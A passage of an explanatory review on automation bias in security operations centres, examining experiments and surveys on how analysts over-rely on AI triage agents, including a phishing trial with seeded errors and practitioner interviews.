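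The explanations above fit into the same formula. Other work competing for attention makes the time spent on a check more valuable. Too much faith in the tool leads analysts to underestimate p, and false alarms can lead them to overestimate it. When responsibility is shared, the analyst spends the fifteen minutes while the organisation bears most of the loss. But the formula only shows which checks are worthwhile. An analyst whose attention has drifted did not weigh up whether to check, so not all over-reliance is a sensible way to save time.

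### Looking for errors that hardly ever come

The 0.1% figure is the weak point in the laptop case. If the true figure were 0.2%, a check would be worth $24 and the analyst should run it.

Analysts can't easily tell these two rates apart from experience. An analyst who checks 20 laptop alerts a day and catches 60% of the agent's errors will find one about every four months if the agent is wrong 0.1% of the time, and one about every two months if it is wrong 0.2% of the time. A few months of good or bad luck could easily hide the difference. An analyst who has stopped checking gets no information, and will probably take seeing no errors as a sign that the agent is reliable.

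After hundreds of uneventful checks, it is also hard to do the next one properly. If the payroll check becomes a habit and the analyst's chance of spotting an error falls from 60% to 10%, the expected benefit falls from $1,500 to $250. The analyst would miss nine in ten errors, but the record would still show a completed review. The check would also still be worth doing by the formula, because the hour costs only $60.

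### Students in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran a classic experiment on automation bias, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In a simple simulated flight, 80 students had to keep a marker on a target while watching gauges. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when a gauge needed a response. The aid was usually right, and all the students could see the gauges.

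The aid failed to prompt students about a few events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97%. The gap is a clean measure of omission errors, because both groups had the same information and differed only in whether they had grown used to being prompted. The aid also sometimes recommended the wrong action, and students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

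Students in a laboratory have little at stake and only brief training, so the size of these effects may not carry over to professionals.

### Pathologists and a fallible AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate. For half of the images in each round, a timer counted down from ten seconds. The AI's estimates came from a real system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

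Participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI when there was no timer, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when there was one. But participants always used the AI in the second round, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which a sample needs for a certain kind of DNA test. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 decisions with AI, a participant crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. The AI corrected a mistake in 29 of these and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38. By this measure the advice introduced slightly more errors than it corrected, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. For example, a pathologist who moves from 29% to 24% when the true value is 26% gets closer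 to it but ends up on the wrong side of the threshold.

The 38 harmful switches are 7% of all the decisions made with AI, and Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found 6% to 11%. The share of wrong advice that people accepted would be higher. If the AI had given wrong advice in a quarter of cases (an invented figure), that would be 140 times, and 38 is 27% of 140. However, some participants may have switched simply because they saw a borderline image a little differently two weeks later. The study can't rule this out because nobody judged the images twice without AI.

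The researchers also measured how far the AI's number pulled the participants' estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a regression, Rosbach and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.44 for the AI's advice and 0.55 for the participant's own first estimate. Earlier research they cite found that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, although another study found about 45% when the adviser was an algorithm.

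Averaging two independent estimates is a good strategy if they are about equally reliable, so a weight near one half isn't a mistake in itself. But participants also moved, though less strongly, towards AI estimates that were worse than their own, which is more worrying.

### Time pressure and expertise

In the pathology experiment, the weight participants gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the timer to 0.48 with it, but the number of harmful switches was the same in each condition, at 19 out of 280. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the timer and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so chance could also explain the difference.

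Earlier findings are also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. One plausible reason is that hurrying can discourage people both from checking advice and from seeking it out. When the advice is a single number on the screen, accepting it is the quickest option, so people in a hurry will check it less. But if using the tool means opening another window and reading a page of reasoning, they may skip it and trust their own first impression. A SOC could see both effects if its tools present their output differently.

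Expertise has no simple effect either. In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants gave the AI less weight, and so did those who had been more confident when working alone. Greater confidence while using the AI, however, was associated with more reliance on it. A study of doctors by Dreiseitl and Binder, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed with it. Relying less on advice helps only when the advice is bad, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced people may also ignore correct advice.

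Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Airbus and Boeing cockpits as a case study and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even in highly trained pilots.

Skill at the task may lead analysts to check a tool's advice more often, while experience with the tool may lead them to check it less. A skilled analyst checks faster and finds more errors, so more checks are worth doing. But the same analyst may have watched the tool be right for two years, and so may put the chance that it is wrong close to zero. Researchers who record only "years of experience" mix these two effects, which could explain some of the disagreement between their results.

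### From the cockpit to the SOC

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) applied these ideas to security in a review, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*. They selected 48 articles from about 700 search results, including duplicates, across four databases. They mapped where SOCs use automation or researchers have proposed it, from triage to incident response, and discussed the implications of each use for analysts. They also noted whether each article favoured keeping a human in the loop. From this they drew up 16 requirements for tools, such as showing a tool's past reliability and its confidence in a particular recommendation.

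The review makes a reasonable case that the conditions for automation bias exist in SOCs. But it collected articles about tools and their implications and did not observe analysts using them, so it could not show how often analysts follow wrong advice or whether a tool that met all 16 requirements would reduce the problem.

In a later survey, *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), Tilbury and Flowerday asked 720 analysts how they wanted to divide tasks with automation. Analysts preferred to do a task entirely themselves or automate it fully, and had little desire for anything in between. Reviewing a tool's verdicts falls in between, so many SOCs may be asking analysts to do work they don't want. The survey covers only preferences, so it doesn't show how well analysts review those verdicts.

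Several conditions from the older research are present in a SOC, some in a stronger form. Alert queues give analysts the competing tasks that Parasuraman and Manzey associate with complacency. Attacks are also much rarer than errors were in the experiments. The pathologists' AI made substantial errors on about half of the images, which regularly reminded them that it was fallible, while an analyst might review a good agent for months without seeing a serious mistake. Feedback also comes late. An analyst who closes a real attack may never find out, or may find out only when the stolen data appear for sale, whereas a pilot who trusts a faulty instrument will often find out within minutes.

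Unlike medicine and aviation, security has an opponent, who can buy the same detection product as the victim and practise against it, or set off hundreds of false alarms so that analysts stop responding to a rule. An analyst can't treat p as a fixed property of the tool, because attackers will look for the cases that nobody checks. If they learned that the SOC never reviews odd logins on office laptops, they could make their attacks look like those logins. The agent's error rate on those alerts might then rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the value of a check from $12 to $120. The analysts would have no way of noticing, because they had reasonably stopped checking those alerts when a check was worth $12.

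## What do analysts do when the AI is wrong?

To study how people respond to wrong advice, an experimenter has to know the right answers in advance. One method is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among a tool's outputs and see whether reviewers catch them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) used seeded errors to test a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into giving up a password or opening something harmful).

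### A phishing queue with seeded errors

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 reported emails. For every email, they could open a screenshot, the underlying text, the links, pictures of the linked pages, and a safe copy of any attachment. They labeled each email "malicious" or "not malicious" and couldn't change an answer afterward. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups.

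| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Flagged emails first | Its verdict and reasons |
| Blind | 59 | Flagged emails first | Nothing |

The Blind group didn't know that an agent had sorted their queue.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to study. For a missed attack, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached its explanation for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation the agent had written for a real one. For a false alarm, Bono gave a harmless email a "malicious" verdict and an explanation written for a malicious email. Bono made sure that no borrowed explanation obviously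 contradicted the email it was attached to.

Each queue had four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent classified correctly, plus one seeded missed attack and one seeded false alarm. The agent's precision and recall were therefore both 80%, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Before starting, the Aware analysts learned that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

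### How much faster and more accurate?

Bono's main result is that Aware analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that analysts read only the emails the agent flags, as they do with Microsoft's product, which closes the others itself. In the trial, analysts read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the figure afterwards from their work on the flagged ones. The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on the original 93 emails. With precision and recall of 80%, the gain is about fivefold if 12% of the reported emails are malicious, as in that set, and about threefold if 20% are.

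Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the agent's ordering of the queue and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. The split comes from repeating the calculation with the Blind group, who had the same order but no verdicts. But most of that 83% comes from skipping the unflagged emails. Simply putting the flagged ones first doesn't save much time if analysts still read everything. The Aware group took about 50 minutes to read the whole queue and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (Bono gives the times per email in seconds, but they only make sense as minutes.)

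The productivity measure also ignores the attacks that the agent misses. For the assisted analysts, it is:

malicious emails found per minute = (agent's precision × share of correctly flagged emails that analysts confirm) / minutes per flagged email

This formula doesn't include the agent's recall, so an agent could flag the ten most obvious of every hundred phishing emails, close the other ninety as harmless, and still get an excellent score.

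The F1 score combines precision and recall, so it takes missed attacks into account. It was 0.53 for the control group. For Aware analysts reviewing only flagged emails, it was 0.93 with a perfect agent and 0.77 with one at 80% precision and recall. Most of the improvement came from precision. Analysts working alone raised many false alarms and called 35% of the ordinary harmless emails malicious.

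### Wrong verdicts in both directions

Bono also compared how the Aware and control groups judged each kind of email when they read the whole queue. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference between the groups.

| Email and agent's verdict | What the analysts did | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.37 |
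| Harmless, correctly cleared | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The last row shows the trial's clearest evidence of over-reliance. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, while analysts without the agent missed 17% of such emails.

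For false alarms, the difference was small. More than half of the Aware analysts agreed with the agent's wrong "malicious" verdict, but almost half of the control group made the same mistake without any advice. These emails must have looked suspicious anyway, so the Aware group's agreement alone doesn't show blind acceptance.

Bono's conclusion that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts may be right, but the evidence is limited because each analyst saw only one seeded false alarm. About 30 of the 56 Aware analysts misjudged it, compared with about 25 of the 52 controls. With groups this small, the agent's true effect on the error rate could range from a decrease of 13 percentage points to an increase of 25 (a rough 95% range calculated from the group sizes). The same calculation for missed attacks gives an increase of 12 to 46 points, so the agent very likely does cause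 analysts to miss more attacks, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

Bono also points out that Aware analysts spent 53% longer on each malicious email than the control group, which suggests they were investigating rather than just agreeing. But most of the malicious emails were at the front of their queue, and people may read more slowly when they start an unfamiliar task.

The order of the emails could have affected the missed attacks too. In the Aware group, the wrongly cleared email always came in the last 20, after five emails that were nearly all malicious. Some analysts may have noticed the pattern or become tired. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results would show how much of the gap came from order. Bono's published comparison of errors leaves that group out.

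A wrong "harmless" verdict would do more damage than a wrong "malicious" one because an analyst has less reason to inspect an email after an all-clear than after a warning. Deferring to the agent was also quite a sensible strategy for the participants, who knew that 95% of the all-clears were correct and whose pay depended on both speed and accuracy. Someone who accepted all 20 without opening an email would have been right 19 times and saved more than half an hour.

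It also improved their overall accuracy. About 83% of the Aware group's verdicts were correct, compared with 68% of the control group's (calculated from the table). A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would not see that analysts were missing nearly three times as many of the attacks that the agent had cleared.

### Would real errors be easier to catch?

The missed attacks that Bono seeded may have been easier to catch than real ones. Bono made them from emails the agent had correctly identified, so they presumably contained recognisable signs of phishing. The attacks a real agent misses will tend to have fewer such signs, so analysts may miss them more often too. But a real agent might give a faulty explanation that a careful reader could recognise as wrong, whereas Bono deliberately left out obvious contradictions.

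Errors were also more common in the trial than they would be at work. One in 20 of the cleared emails was malicious. With the same agent and a queue that is 12% malicious, about one in 37 would be. A session of about an hour is too short to show how analysts' attention changes over several months.

Bono works at Microsoft, which was testing its own product. He excluded 13 responses that scored below 40% (three from the Aware group, six from the Blind group and four from the control group) and reports that this didn't change the results qualitatively. He did publish an unflattering result, that analysts missed far more of the attacks the agent had cleared, which makes the other results somewhat easier to trust.

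### Should people review only what the agent flags?

Bono supports letting the agent close emails it judges benign without an analyst reading them, and calls this the "resolve-benign protocol". Analysts mostly agree with the agent's benign verdicts, so having them read those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

The trial's rates can be used to estimate the harm this would do, though the calculation here isn't from Bono's paper. It assumes 100 malicious emails and an agent that flags 80 of them. Analysts confirm 88% of the flagged attacks, and if they also read the emails the agent cleared, they catch 54% of the 20 attacks it missed.

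- reviewing only flagged emails: 80 × 0.88 = about 70 caught
- reviewing everything: 80 × 0.88 + 20 × 0.54 = about 81 caught

Reading the cleared emails therefore catches about 11 more attacks. In the trial's mix of emails, analysts would need roughly 12 hours to read the 400 cleared emails at the Aware group's average speeds. They would also wrongly call about 53 harmless emails malicious. Each extra attack caught would take a little over an hour of reading and come with about five false alarms. If only 12% of reported emails were malicious, analysts would have about 745 cleared emails to read, and each extra catch would take about two hours.

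At $60 an hour, the extra reading costs roughly $70 per attack caught in the trial's mix and $125 in the more realistic mix, not counting time wasted on false alarms. One stolen password can cost a company far more than that, so reading everything looks worthwhile for a team with time to spare. I don't think it's fair for Bono to call the benefit "minimal" when the extra reading catches more than half of the attacks that the agent let through.

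The case for Bono's rule is much stronger for a team that can't read all its reports. Twelve hours spent on flagged emails from a backlog would catch well over 100 attacks, compared with 11 from reading the cleared ones. Such a team should read everything the agent has flagged before anything the agent has cleared.

Reading the cleared emails helps less when the agent's recall is higher. The next table shows the same calculation for better agents.

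| Agent's recall | Caught, flagged emails only | Caught, all emails |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 81 |
| 90% | 79 | 85 |
| 95% | 84 | 86 |

Analysts without the agent caught 79 in 100, so under Bono's rule an agent needs a recall of about 90% to match them. The table also optimistically assumes that analysts would keep catching 54% of the agent's misses as these became rarer.

Estimated recall for Aware analysts who review only flagged emails was nine percentage points lower than for the control group, or four points lower after adjusting for experience. Bono had suggested three points as an example of an acceptable difference. Bono reports that the difference was not statistically significant and concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss.

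A team could also reduce analysts' tendency to agree with the agent by having someone read the cleared emails without seeing its verdict. The control group caught 83% of the wrongly cleared attacks, and if these readers did as well, the total caught would rise from 81 to 87. But they would take about 16 hours instead of 12 and raise about 133 false alarms instead of 53.

Attackers can learn to imitate the emails that nobody reads, which is another reason for caution. A compromise would be to let the agent close most reports but have someone read every cleared email sent to staff who can make payments or reset passwords.

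### Early mistakes and confident wording

Each analyst in Bono's trial saw only one error of each kind, so the results don't show how trust changes after someone catches the AI in a mistake. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied this in a simulated SOC. Participants worked through alerts with an AI tool that recommended a priority and severity for each. Some of its recommendations were misleading. The researchers logged decisions, response times and disagreements with the tool, and regularly asked participants to explain their reasoning.

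Some participants accepted more of the recommendations and decided faster as the session went on. Others came across a misleading recommendation early and kept checking and overriding the tool even after it had become reliable. Participants tended to stay in the pattern they had settled into, and a serious failure was more likely to change their behaviour than a gradual improvement.

Participants, even some of the sceptics, also accepted recommendations more often when the wording was assertive than when it was hedged. Several mentioned the tool's tone when they explained their decisions. A run of high-confidence recommendations also sped up the shift towards automatic acceptance.

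These findings are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Malamas and Koutras don't state how many people took part or how large the effects were, and not all the participants were professional analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour. If so, everyone met the early errors, and the sceptics may just have been the people who noticed them. The study would then show that people who spot an early mistake stay suspicious, which is different from showing that early mistakes make people suspicious.

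Confident wording may have played a part in Bono's trial too. In a sample explanation for a harmless email, the agent wrote that it had detected no indicators of malicious behaviour. Bono reused explanations like this one for the seeded errors, so the agent would have sounded as certain when it wrongly called an email harmless as when it was right.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation.

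| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 62.7 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 | 77.9 |

The written reasoning was the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the last column "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the tool. A higher score therefore means more trust, not necessarily better-placed trust. Rajhans doesn't report separate results for alerts where the AI was wrong, so it's unclear from the overall accuracy figures whether the more detailed explanations helped participants catch its errors or just persuaded them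 to accept correct advice more often.

### Trials that didn't test wrong advice

The best-known earlier trials compared people with and without an AI tool, but didn't include seeded errors. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft's security assistant on 147 professionals and, separately, 149 novices. Participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and an email fraud, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a summary of the incident.

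In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, randomly assigned 148 people working in SOCs and incident response to investigate two alerts, either manually or with Dropzone AI's agent. One alert concerned access to cloud storage and the other a series of failed logins. Dropzone supported the project but, according to the Alliance, had no influence on its content. The accuracy figures below come from the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025).

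| Trial | Time saved with AI | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, professionals | 23% | 9.7 out of 15 | 9.1 out of 15 |
| Copilot, novices | 26% | 9.7 out of 15 | 7.2 out of 15 |
| Dropzone, storage alert | 45% | 97% | 68% |
| Dropzone, login alert | 61% | 85% | 63% |

The Copilot time savings are estimates of how much longer people without it would have needed to reach the same accuracy. But professionals were 26% slower with Copilot when choosing a response to the attack, perhaps because the tool often took more than 20 seconds to open.

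Novices with Copilot scored almost the same as professionals with it, possibly because the questions mostly tested things Copilot could answer. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were closely linked to its capabilities. Such a test can show how much good answers help, but not what analysts do when an answer is wrong.

The grading of the written summaries had a similar gap, because the researchers didn't check for unsupported claims. They used a language model to count how many of 15 key facts each summary contained. Professionals with Copilot included about seven, compared with fewer than five for those without it. A participant who pasted in a Copilot summary with a made-up claim would have got full credit for the correct facts and lost nothing for the made-up claim. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below random guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

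Participants were poor judges of how much the tool had helped. Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only five minutes longer than the Copilot group. Part of the gap between these figures arose because many people in the control group gave up early, but the gap is still a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask analysts how much time AI saves them.

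The Alliance hasn't reported any case in its study where Dropzone's agent reached the wrong conclusion. It chose escalated alerts in which "humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", according to the report as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). If the agent's conclusions were correct, participants could have scored well by accepting them without checking. On the login alert, 15% of assisted participants got the answer wrong, and the published figures don't show whether they rejected correct advice or followed incorrect advice.

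Both groups were about equally confident in their answers, and Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that the improvement didn't come from over-reliance. But equal confidence doesn't rule out over-reliance, because someone who accepts correct advice without checking it may feel as sure as someone who verifies every step. The article also gives much higher accuracy figures for the manual group, 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 percentage points.

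A much smaller evaluation accidentally uncovered a real mistake by an agent. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, WOSOC workshop on security operations, February 2026) describes an agent the three researchers built while two of them worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. The two processed each of eight real tickets both manually and with the agent, and reported that the agent cut the time by about 40%.

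The published times add up to a 36% time saving with the agent, but most of it depends on which method the researchers used first. The agent saved 56% on tickets they had already done manually, but only 4% on tickets they did with the agent first, because they already knew the case when they repeated it by hand. Comparing only the first attempt at each ticket gives a saving of 37%, but this compares four tickets done with the agent to four different tickets done manually.

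Wrong advice came up in one ticket described by Banstola and colleagues, although they didn't set out to test it. A detection rule had flagged web traffic as a possible attack on a database. The agent declared the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server, based on the alert's description and the bad reputation of the sender's address. The analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, which was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

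The analyst in this case had helped build the agent and knew its weaknesses. The agent had also raised a false alarm and recommended taking a server offline, which most people would want to check first. A wrong all-clear would have given the analyst much less reason to look at the traffic.

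## How does trust in these tools play out in working security teams?

In a working SOC, nobody knows in advance which of an agent's verdicts are wrong, so most of the evidence comes from practitioners describing their own work. They can describe years of daily use, which a one-hour trial can't reproduce, but they can't report mistakes they never noticed.

### Analysts who expected false alarms

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. Only two of the survey respondents used tools based on machine learning. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed. Respondents were much less sure whether their tools frequently missed attacks, which makes sense because analysts rarely see those attacks. Five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

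The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The researchers concluded that most of these alarms were benign triggers, meaning legitimate activity had set them off. One interviewee's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

An analyst can recognise that alarm as harmless only by knowing what the customer sells. At another SOC, analysts investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and eventually learned that it came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either.

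False alarms also made teams reluctant to let software act by itself. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business. Analysts at outsourced SOCs passed doubtful alarms on to customers because they feared fines or looking incompetent, so an analyst may escalate an alarm without believing it.

### Managers deciding what AI may do alone

For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts, most of them senior managers, at 23 organisations between November 2023 and January 2024. They asked which tasks the experts would give to AI and how independently it should work.

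The experts considered how well a task suited AI, how urgent it was, how far they trusted the tool, and what they would gain by using it instead of a person. They also considered how much damage a mistake could do and whether they could undo the mistake. If an attack would be damaging and the response was reversible, many preferred an AI that acted too quickly over one that waited.

Reversibility is a good test of risk for an action such as locking an account, because a user who is wrongly locked out will complain and an administrator can unlock the account. It works less well for closing an alert, because a SOC can reopen the alert in seconds but only if somebody discovers that the verdict was wrong. A manager who considers only whether an action is technically reversible could class wrongly closing an alert, the agent's most dangerous mistake, as low risk.

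Seven of the 27 said they did not trust AI. Others expected to supervise it closely at first and less closely as they saw good results. But good results provide little information about rare errors, as the laptop example in an earlier section showed.

### From "chasing ghosts" to missed attacks

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. By then, practitioners could discuss language models from experience. The participants included seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red team members and six SOC managers or CISOs.

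Each participant rated five risks: fabricated information, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because participants feared it would lead to missed attacks. One CISO said of the change, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

The ranking covers only the risks the researchers listed. They left out attacks on the model itself, such as hidden instructions planted in the data it reads, but many participants raised these unprompted and might have rated them even higher. The definition participants received also described over-reliance as "excessive dependence", which already implies that something has gone wrong.

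It is also hard to say whether concern has shifted over time, because the difference between the 2022 and 2026 interviews may come from the tools people were discussing. A detection rule raises alarms, so its visible mistakes are false alarms, while a language model that explains or closes alerts can also wrongly reassure people. In an earlier study that both interview studies cite, Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not consider false alarms a major issue.

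These tools still raise false alarms. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule.

Most of the participants wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. How much extra work this creates depends on how many more alerts people must read. Suppose an agent reviews 10,000 alerts, 100 of them attacks, under two hypothetical settings.

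| | Balanced setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Harmless alerts flagged | 198 (2%) | 990 (10%) |
| Alerts for people to read | 278 | 1,085 |

The cautious setting flags 15 more attacks than the balanced one, but also 792 more harmless alerts, or about 53 false alarms for each extra attack. That could be worthwhile if analysts read the longer queue just as carefully. But if they confirm 90% of the attacks in the short queue and only 75% in the long one, they catch 72 attacks with the balanced setting and 71 with the cautious one, which gives them nearly four times as much to read.

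### Why practitioners think people over-rely

Most participants blamed people more than the technology for over-reliance, and Thurner and colleagues grouped the participants' explanations into seven human factors. The last column compares these factors with the experiments in the previous two sections.

| Factor | What practitioners described | How it compares with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust the tool more than senior colleagues do | Experienced pathologists gave an AI less weight |
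| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | The trials were too short to test this |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically | Some participants in a simulated SOC accepted more advice as the session went on |
| Time pressure | Busy analysts use the output as a shortcut | Results are mixed |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less capacity to question an answer | Bono's trial could not separate tiredness from the effect of the verdicts |
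| Presentation bias | A wrong explanation can still be coherent | Assertive wording increased acceptance in the simulated SOC |
| Identification | People feel less accountable when they share a decision with AI | Psychologists have offered the same explanation for older automation |

One SOC manager described how normalisation might happen. People use a language model in daily life and it works, so they start using it in security operations. One day they skip the review because that's easier, then they skip it again, and the model ends up making the decisions without anyone having chosen to hand them over.

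This account is believable, but it describes what the manager expected to happen. The interviews can't show how common the pattern is or which of the seven factors matters most. A few participants admitted they didn't always verify a model's output. The true number may be higher, because people tend to give interviewers the answers they think they should.

Participants also recommended safeguards they didn't use. Almost all suggested letting the model look up the organisation's own records before answering, but only one reported doing this. Almost all thought running models on their own premises would be an easy way to reduce the risk of data leaks, yet 19 used commercial cloud models in their SOCs. Most also said that a person should verify the model's output. Given the other gaps between what participants recommended and what they did, a CISO shouldn't assume that this checking happens.

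### Two-thirds misled at least once

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations were using AI or planning to. Only 10% were SOC analysts. Bromiley works at Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, and SANS Institute lists 14 sponsors for the survey, including Microsoft, Google and the automation vendor Swimlane.

Respondents were asked how many times in the past 12 months an AI security tool's guidance had led their team in the wrong direction.

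| Times misled | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1–5 | 23% |
| 6–10 | 20% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |
| Unknown | 3% |
| Don't use AI | 1% |

About two-thirds of respondents had therefore noticed at least one piece of bad guidance. Their answers can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody reported how often their team had used the tool. A team misled 20 times in 10,000 uses has a much more reliable tool than one misled five times in 50. The question also doesn't distinguish between an hour wasted on a false lead and an attack that got through.

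The 32% who answered "never" are hard to interpret because teams can report only the errors they discover. Suppose the same tool gives two teams 100 wrong answers each. If one team discovers 15 and reports 11 to 20 errors, while the other discovers none and reports "never", the more careful team would appear to have the worse tool. Only 25% of organisations in the survey tracked recall, so most had no measure of how many attacks their AI missed.

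Practitioners also seem to be getting more disappointed with AI. In 2026, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how it detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor, thinks teams are now using AI at a scale where its problems show, and doubts that it has got worse. The survey can't show whether he is right. The shortcomings included false alarms, trouble recognising new threats, and confident wrong answers, so security teams now seem to worry about both kinds of error.

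Respondents also chose the areas in which they were confident in AI decisions without human involvement. Threat classification came first at 49%, followed by vulnerability prioritisation at 40% and alert triage at 37%. Only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. The gap between the last two figures is strange, because an agent that triages alerts by itself has to judge which threats are real. Some respondents may have taken triage to mean ranking alerts without closing any. A CISO who asks a team whether it trusts AI with triage should first say whether the agent will only rank alerts or also close them.

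### Why confidence doesn't show that people catch errors

Swimlane surveyed 500 security professionals and leaders in the US and UK, all at organisations already using AI. The survey ran between August and September, according to TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 92% of respondents were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation.

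The 92% is the share of people who felt confident. Nobody tested them with wrong recommendations, so the share of errors they would catch could be much higher or lower.

Analysts can't work out from memory what share of an agent's mistakes they catch, because they don't know about the ones they missed. Suppose an agent gives an analyst 1,000 verdicts in a year and 20 are wrong. The analyst notices four and corrects them. That is a catch rate of 20%, but the analyst knows of no other mistakes and so has good reason to feel confident.

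An analyst who is good at recognising wrong verdicts from the logs can still miss one by not opening them. In Bono's trial, analysts who used the agent missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% among analysts who worked without it.

Almost half of Swimlane's respondents said they would rely on their own judgement if a recommendation conflicted with the available evidence or could disrupt business operations. Both are sensible reasons to intervene, but an analyst may see neither when a tool wrongly labels an alert harmless. Closing the alert doesn't disrupt operations, and the analyst will only find conflicting evidence by looking for it.

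Respondents' most common concern about expanding AI use was over-reliance, which roughly one in five named as their biggest worry. So people who felt able to catch a bad recommendation still worried that their teams would rely on AI too much. They may think their colleagues are less careful than they are, or they may trust their own skill but doubt that they will keep using it.

### What analysts stop learning

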